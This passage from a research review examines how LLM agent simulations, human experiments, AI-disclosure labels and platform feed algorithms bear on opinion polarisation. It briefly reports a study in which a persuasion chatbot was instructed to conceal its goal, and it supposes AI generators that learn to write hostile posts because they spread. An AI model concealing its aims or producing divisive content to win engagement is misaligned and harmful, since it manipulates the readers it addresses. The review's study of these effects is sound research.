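No version of the personas matched all the evidence about real people. Agents with full personas exaggerated the gap between respondents' feelings towards the two parties by about 15 points on a 100-point scale. Removing the love and hate lists corrected this but left the network almost completely segregated. In the version where the Democratic agents' ties looked realistic, the gap in feelings was smaller than in the survey. A researcher who checked only one of these measures could have judged either of the last two versions realistic.

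Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem is salience. A survey records a person's views even on questions they rarely think about, and a persona turns each answer into an instruction that applies all the time. Adding other interests to the persona didn't help. Political division stayed the same when the researchers told half the agents that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it.

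Even the layout of a persona can change a simulation's results. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) described the same 100 agents in either bullet points or prose. With GPT-5.2, this changed the correlation between interacting agents' opinions by 0.194, while varying the number of recommended posts changed it by only 0.001. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the layout changed the correlation by only 0.002. A result from one model and one prompt could therefore be an artefact of the prompt's formatting.

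The objection is strongest against using these simulations to estimate how polarised a human public would become. It is weaker against comparisons that change only the feed and keep the same personas. The agents in the October recommender study had an opinion and a level of stubbornness but no party identity, so partisan statements cannot explain the extra polarisation in that study. The size of the effect could still depend on how the prompt described stubbornness.

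Michailidis and colleagues also measured feelings and ties, not changes of opinion. Strong personas do not always keep opinions apart. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues repeated their discussion with agents that were each firmly committed to an assigned side. The opinions of GPT-4.1 agents ended with a spread of 0.75, but those of Claude Opus 5 agents ended with a spread of 0.18, and only 60% of the Claude agents were still on their assigned side. Every Claude Opus 5 agent had kept its side without discussion, so this time the other agents' arguments did change their opinions.

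The personas in these simulations have a real counterpart, because an operator who runs AI accounts on a real platform also has to write instructions for them. If a few partisan sentences can stop simulated agents from following the other side, similar sentences could keep real AI accounts apart, whatever their audiences do.

### Agents on a live platform

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, lets researchers observe agents outside a simulation. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that the average content of Moltbook posts soon stabilised, while individual agents remained diverse. The agents barely adapted to those they interacted with and reached no consensus. So a large population of models in constant contact does not necessarily converge, even though small groups in simulations often do.

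*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month and found a stronger response to popularity. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their later posts drifted away from their stated personas. They also adopted the norms of the communities they posted in. The two findings are compatible if agents respond more to rewards and local conventions than to each other's arguments.

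An agent that changes its posts after one becomes popular behaves a little like a source seeking an audience. But upvotes were not randomly assigned, so whatever made a post popular could also have led the agent to post more. Drift away from a persona also does not show movement in a particular direction on an opinion scale. Upvotes could have drawn the agents towards a common position or into separate niches. Testing which happened would require tracking each agent's stance before and after its popular posts.

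## Experiments with people and measurements on platforms

To test whether people behave as bounded confidence assumes, experimenters can ask for someone's opinion, show them another person's, and ask again. If the assumption holds, the shift in the person's opinion should grow with the distance between the two initial opinions up to the tolerance σ, then drop to zero.

### How far people move towards a distant opinion

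*Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) reports two tests of this kind with students at the University of Groningen. In the simpler one, 89 students rated 31 issues from 0 to 100. They then saw a stranger's rating of one issue and rated that issue again. They repeated this with other issues and strangers, for 617 exchanges in all. In the other test, 100 students had 850 exchanges with live partners, and in about half of these the researchers gave them reasons to dislike the partner.

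The table converts the fitted curves to a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows what a bounded-confidence reader would do with μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.3.

| Distance from the other opinion | Shift towards it, stranger's rating | Shift towards it, live partner | Bounded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0 |

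In both tests, people moved furthest towards the opinions furthest from their own, with no cut-off. With live partners, the curve flattens in the middle of the range, which is the closest the data come to a cut-off, but then it rises again.

Some of the slope could be noise. A student whose opinion is 0.80 away from the stranger's must be within 0.20 of one end of the scale, so a careless second answer is more likely to land closer to the stranger's opinion than further from it. At a distance of zero, any change counts as a move away, and students who already agreed with the stranger did move away by 0.04 on average. A comparison group that answered twice without seeing anyone's opinion would show how much of the slope is due to influence.

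Takács and colleagues looked mainly for repulsion and didn't find it. To make partners less likeable, they told students whether their partner had betrayed them in a Prisoner's Dilemma game, had sent them an insulting message or studied a different subject. The share of students who moved away from their partner's opinion was 8.7% with this treatment and 7.4% without it, a difference chance could easily explain. The treatment was fairly weak, though. The average liking score fell from 60 to 57 out of 100, which is still above neutral.

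Students liked their partners less the more they disagreed, and in the untreated pairs the predicted liking score fell below neutral when their opinions were far apart. They still moved towards those partners' opinions. So a message can narrow a disagreement on an issue while making its author less popular.

The averages also include many people who did not change their opinion at all. With live partners, 58% of students kept exactly the same opinion after seeing their partner's, and 38% still had not changed it after the partners had also exchanged persuasive messages. The later shifts were much smaller than the first ones, whereas the models use the same μ at every meeting.

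Experiments with factual questions gave similar results. In *Modeling influence and opinion evolution in online collective behavior* (2016), Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues recruited 861 people online and found that a model in which people simply average their answers with other people's could predict how they would revise them, including on data not used to fit the model. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (2013), Moussaïd and colleagues asked 59 people to revise their estimates after seeing someone else's. People kept their own answer in 53% of cases, compromised in 43% and adopted the other person's in 4%. Influence weakened when the two answers were very far apart, but such cases were too rare to show whether people ignore distant opinions altogether.

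### Ignoring a source, or moving less

If half of all readers ignore a post and the other half move 40% of the way towards it, the average shift is 20% of the distance, the same as if everyone had moved 20%. A cut-off could therefore show up in the number of people who respond but be missed in the average. Chacoma and Zanette (2015), in *Opinion Formation by Social Influence*, recorded the answers of 85 people to 20 questions before and after influence. They favoured a mixture of this kind over a distance limit as an explanation for earlier results.

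*Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* applies the idea to 15 datasets, among them the Groningen experiments, votes in the US Congress, Reddit discussions and a prediction market. In its model, a person pays attention to one source at a time and responds to it with probability π. A person who responds moves, on average, by

λ × k(d) × d

where d is the distance to the source, λ sets the overall strength, and the curve k describes how distance changes the pull. Under bounded confidence, k is 1 up to the tolerance σ and 0 beyond it. If k is 1 everywhere, people move the same fraction of the way however far they have to go.

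Allowing for attention improved predictions on 14 of the 15 datasets, usually by much more than the choice of curve did. A curve that changed with distance predicted best on nine datasets, and a constant fraction predicted best on five. The remaining dataset, from the Russian network VKontakte, contained no usable sign of influence. In the House and the Senate, influence fell off for distant colleagues, which resembles bounded confidence. People did not move away from distant opinions in any of the datasets, at any distance the data covered.

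In an online game described in *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* (Adams, White and Araujo, 2022), players estimated a position and then saw another estimate, with a note on how reliable it was. In a re-analysis that separated players who responded to the other estimate from those who did not, the responders moved a constant fraction of the distance towards it. An estimated 81% of updates were responses when the source was 80% reliable, against 45% when it was 20% reliable. Even with the more reliable source, players were more likely to keep their own estimate when the other one was far away.

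In the models, it matters most whether the chance of a response ever reaches zero. Suppose a public has two equal camps, everyone talks to a random person at each step, and those who respond move 30% of the way towards that person's opinion. If everyone responds, the gap between the camps halves in about two steps. If only one person in ten responds to the other camp, it takes about 23 steps. With a true cut-off, nobody responds to the other camp and the gap never halves. The human data mostly look like the slow case, so the permanent camps of a strict bounded-confidence model are probably better read as camps that take a long time to merge.

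### Is there any repulsion?

Some studies report that people move away from views they dislike, but a common way of measuring influence can produce this result by accident. For example, a person with an opinion of 0.40 might have two contacts, at 0.30 and 0.90, read only the first contact's post, and move to 0.37. A researcher who can't see what the person read, and so compares the change with the contacts' average of 0.60, will record a move away from the contacts, even though the person moved towards the only opinion they saw.

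Kozitsin's *Opinion Dynamics of Online Social Network Users* (2020) uses three snapshots from 2018 to track 1.66 million VKontakte users' attitudes to President Putin. The 2026 re-analysis lists it among the studies that claim evidence of repulsion, but credits Kozitsin with pointing out the averaging problem. In the VKontakte sample that the re-analysis used, no influence curve predicted opinion changes noticeably better than random drift.

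Tang, Snijders and Flache (2025), in *An Empirical and Simulation Investigation of Bounded Confidence and Negative Influence*, did find people's opinions moving away from those of others. But when they put the estimated effects into a simulation, opinions polarised only slightly. Repulsion of the strength they measured evidently isn't enough to split a population.

People can also become more extreme without being repelled by anyone. Starnini and colleagues describe an experiment by Mäs and Flache which showed that a group can polarise this way when participants exchange arguments as well as opinions. Someone at 0.70 who hears a new argument from another person at 0.70 has one more reason to hold the view and may move to 0.75, whereas averaging their opinions would leave both at 0.70. If this process is common, people who hear only from their own side will become more extreme, and the models'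 rule that the public's range can't widen by itself will fail.

*Deriving an Opinion Dynamics Model from Experimental Data* (Carpentras, Maher and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which people with extreme opinions changed them much less than people with neutral opinions did. A model that included this pattern and two others from the experiment could turn an unpolarised population into a polarised one. In the bounded-confidence models, by contrast, a person with an opinion of 0.05 changes it as easily as a person with an opinion of 0.50.

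The Groningen experiments deliberately left out party labels and group identities, and the re-analysis estimated one curve for everybody, so neither can rule out repulsion from a particular hated group. This limit matters for media because a post from an account with a flag and a party slogan in its profile is a different stimulus from an anonymous number on a screen.

### What people accept and what they choose to read

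In the 2014 model, the tolerance σ determines both whether a reader's opinion moves and whether the reader counts towards the source's audience. The experiments test only the effect on opinion, because participants had to look at whatever the researchers showed them, whereas people on a platform can scroll past a post.

People can be influenced by posts they would not choose to read. Suppose a reader at 0.20 would move towards any post they read, but chooses only posts within 0.2 of their own view. An experiment that assigned them posts would find no distance at which posts stopped influencing them, but on a platform they would still not read a source at 0.60.

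Luan (2026), in *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, interprets the range of opinions among each user's contacts in terms of bounded confidence. This evidence doesn't settle the matter either, because it describes users' contacts, not how users respond to opinions. A user at 0.50 whose contacts all lie between 0.30 and 0.70 might be open to a post at 0.90 but never see one.

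In the theory where sources choose their own positions, two sources move apart because distant readers drop out. This requires only that people choose what to read by how close it is to their own views, so the laboratory results leave the sources' incentive to move apart unchanged. They do weaken the prediction that the two audiences then stay divided, because people who can be moved by distant views will drift back together if they still meet each other.

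### Labels that tell readers a message came from an AI

Experiments with persuasive messages have found little sign that an AI label shrinks the range of readers whom a source can move.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written the message, some saw a label saying that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The average rise differed by 0.1 points between participants who saw the AI label and those who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

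A rough calculation converts this result into a tolerance, σ. Suppose opinions are evenly spread from 0 to 1 and the message sits at 1. If everybody within σ of the message moves the same fraction of the way towards it, the average shift is proportional to σ². Cutting the tolerance from 1 to 0.5 would remove three quarters of the effect. The confidence interval is consistent with the AI label having removed at most about 18% of the effect, which corresponds to a tolerance of roughly 0.9. Real participants didn't start evenly spread, so this figure is only a guide, but a label that halved people's tolerance would have been easy to detect.

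Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm views, to give the message a good chance of working. Labels might matter more on abortion or immigration. They seemed to matter for older participants, who moved about three points less when the message carried an AI label than a human one.

In an earlier experiment described in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people judged identical arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as AI. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. These findings are consistent with the null result if people rate a message lower when it is labelled as AI but still let it change their minds. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*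 (2026) reports this pattern for a flattering chatbot. Its 2,610 participants saw banners that ranged from a plain statement that the chatbot was an AI to a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong.

### Labels that tell readers what the AI wants

People do respond to the source's purpose. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They ran the experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU began requiring that users be told when they are talking to an AI.

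| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 |
| The same label and the chatbot's actual instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label probably failed because it gave people no new information. Even without it, 98% to 99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI. The instructions did add new information, since they revealed which side the chatbot would argue for, how it would do so, and that it was supposed to hide its goal.

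In a bounded-confidence model, the halved effect could come from a narrower tolerance or a smaller step μ. A narrower tolerance would stop the policy's opponents from moving but would not change how far people near the chatbot's position move. A smaller step would reduce everyone's shift. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that the disclosure's effect depended on a participant's initial support, which fits a smaller step somewhat better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a general warning before the conversation gives some protection.

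Political allegiance works in a similar way. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view on economic policy that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before ChatGPT tried to talk participants out of their view, some of them read that it had been trained on data skewed towards the other party's sources, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

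Without the message, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With it, agreement fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share of people who dropped the view completely was 34% without the message and 22% with it. Participants who had seen the message wrote and argued more, rather than withdrawing from the conversation.

An AI that people believed to be on the other side still moved them towards its position on average, by about three quarters as much as usual. This is the closest these experiments come to testing whether a partisan AI source drives people away from its position.

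The label experiments give no strong reason to add a separate tolerance for AI to the 2014 model. It would be better to let μ depend on what readers think the source is trying to do. An AI account that openly campaigns for a side would then move its readers more slowly than one that seems neutral.

These experiments differ from a feed, however, because participants read one message or held one conversation, and had to finish it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that their results don't cover labels on posts in a feed, where people may not know who wrote something. Such labels might lead people to skip AI posts, which would reduce an AI account's audience even if the labels didn't make the posts less persuasive.

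### X's feed and opinions on issues

An AI system that writes posts to maximise engagement reaches its readers through a feed that ranks posts by engagement. Field experiments can test how such a feed affects people, whoever writes the posts.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) describe the largest recent experiment on X in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they paid American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, and 4,965 people completed the study. Because the researchers knew which feed each person had used before, they could separate the effects of switching the algorithm on from those of switching it off.

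Switching on the algorithmic feed moved opinions to the right. Among the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's President Zelensky. An index of all these attitudes rose by 0.12 standard deviations.

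Affective polarisation didn't change, and neither did party identification. The estimates for both were close to zero and fairly precise.

In the models' terms, this looks more like a shared slant than a split. But the average can shift by the same amount whether or not the gap widens. Suppose half of a public is at 0.40 and half at 0.60. If everyone moves up by 0.02, the average rises to 0.52 and the gap stays at 0.20. If only the upper half moves, by 0.04, the average also rises to 0.52, but the gap grows to 0.24. One result from Gauthier and colleagues points to the second pattern, because the change in views of the Trump investigations seemed to be concentrated among Trump's more loyal supporters. For the other issues, the averages don't show which pattern occurred.

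Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on political attitudes. Similarly, in the experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, a chronological feed changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on their attitudes or on polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that attitudes didn't measurably change when the algorithm was switched off because people had started to follow conservative activists while on the algorithmic feed, and kept following them afterwards. The same explanation could apply to the 2020 result, which many readers took to mean that feed algorithms have no political effect.

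Most simulated feeds don't carry follows over from one step to the next, because they choose afresh from everyone each time. If follows persist, an AI account needs the algorithm's help only once per reader, and it then keeps its audience even if the platform stops promoting it.

The cause of the shift was also specific to X, whose algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted those from traditional news outlets. An engagement-based feed on a platform with different users or a different owner could have moved people the other way or not at all.

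### X's feed and feelings about the other party

Piccardi and colleagues changed what was in the feed instead of turning the algorithm on or off. As participants scrolled through X, a browser extension moved posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down in their feeds.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), the preprint of their study, reports the results on a warmth scale from 0 to 100 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group. In a parallel experiment, people who saw more of them felt 2.5 degrees colder. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the first effect. According to the preprint, the effects are comparable to about three years of past growth in hostility between American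 partisans.

Changing the amount of hostility in a feed changed how people felt about the other party, but switching X's whole algorithm on or off did not. A third study makes this difference harder to explain. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's engagement ranking showed users with those a chronological feed would have shown. The ranking favoured angry posts and posts hostile to the other side, and users reported that the political posts it chose made them feel worse about their opponents.

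One would expect an algorithm that supplies extra hostility to make people feel colder towards the other party over seven weeks. Perhaps the extra hostility was much smaller than the change Piccardi and colleagues made. The measurements also differ. Milli and colleagues asked for reactions to particular posts, and those reactions may fade within hours, while Gauthier and colleagues asked about the parties in a survey at the end.

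For AI-written posts, the reranking experiment may be the most relevant of the three, because it isolates the effect of hostility, which a generator can control. A system that learned to write hostile posts because they spread would produce more of the kind of post that Piccardi and colleagues moved up the feed. Its effect would depend on how many of its posts people saw, and a few accounts among thousands would change a feed far less than the extension did.

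### Commercial systems that learn from clicks

Companies already run audience-maximising generators, though the published cases write advertisements and notifications, not political posts.

*Let AI Entertain You* (2023) describes an early experiment at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. The company used a language model to draft subject lines for its notification emails. A second model, trained on users' responses, selected among the drafts by rejecting those unlikely to get people to open the email. Visits to the site rose by about 1%.

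*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that Meta has since trained a language model by reinforcement learning, with past advertisements' click rates as the reward. The model suggests variations on text that advertisers supply. In a ten-week trial with nearly 35,000 advertisers and 640,000 ad variations, its texts got 6.7% more clicks than those of a model Meta had trained only to imitate good advertisements.

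This is good evidence that the method works on real people and at scale, for which El and Zou's test with 38 human judges was only suggestive. It is little evidence about whether the method moves positions on an opinion scale, because the advertiser chooses the product. The model can improve an advertisement for running shoes, but it can't sell something else instead. If an operator similarly fixed the stance of a political account, click training would change how the account argued but not its place on the opinion scale.

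When thousands of competing advertisers use the same model, as they do in this market, what it has learned about winning clicks shapes all their texts. Those texts could therefore become more alike without any advertiser copying another. Political accounts that rely on the same commercial model might converge in style for the same reason.

### How many posts are AI-written, and who reads them

Estimates of the amount of AI text on social platforms depend on detectors, which miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) applied a detector to posts from January 2022 to October 2024. The estimated AI share rose from about 2% to 37% on Medium and 39% on Quora, but only from 1.3% to 2.5% on Reddit. The figures for January 2022, ten months before the release of ChatGPT, are probably mostly human text wrongly flagged as AI, so Reddit's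 true share in 2024 could have been very small. Models have improved greatly since then, so these numbers are mainly useful for showing how unevenly AI text first spread.

A count of posts doesn't measure how many people read them. If AI accounts wrote 40% of the posts on a platform, but each of those posts got a tenth as many readers as a human post, AI posts would make up about 6% of what people read.

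In *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The pages had received hundreds of millions of engagements, and one image had 40 million views. Facebook's feed also showed such images to people who didn't follow the pages. This shows that a recommender can spread AI content widely. But most of the operators wanted followers and money and had no political message, so the study doesn't show which political side an operator would choose.

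### Choosing a side for the traffic

The best-known example of people choosing political content for the audience it attracts is from Veles, a small town in Macedonia. In November 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that residents were running more than 100 websites about American politics. Many of the operators were teenagers who wanted advertising income and had no stake in the election. Some had tried left-wing material, but stories in favour of Donald Trump did better on Facebook than anything else, so they published those.

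The operators' behaviour fits the theory of sources that look for the best position. The sites were free and readers could follow as many as they liked, and the operators gathered where they found the most clicks instead of dividing the electorate among themselves. The operators had no opposing link to anybody. An operator with a language model could try both sides in an afternoon and would have the same reason to settle on whichever paid better.

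Still, one town is weak evidence for a general rule. Reporters noticed Veles because so many sites there were doing the same thing, and operators who had each found a different niche would have been much harder to spot.

No published study appears to have measured whether AI accounts that seek an audience cluster around the same positions or spread out. Researchers have counted posts for AI text and engagements for AI images, and the feed experiments don't separate AI authors from human ones. A direct measurement would need a set of accounts known to be AI-run, the stance of their posts over several months, and the overlap between their audiences. The overlap is essential because it would show whether readers of one account are unavailable to the others. Platforms hold most of these data, but outside researchers generally can't get them.
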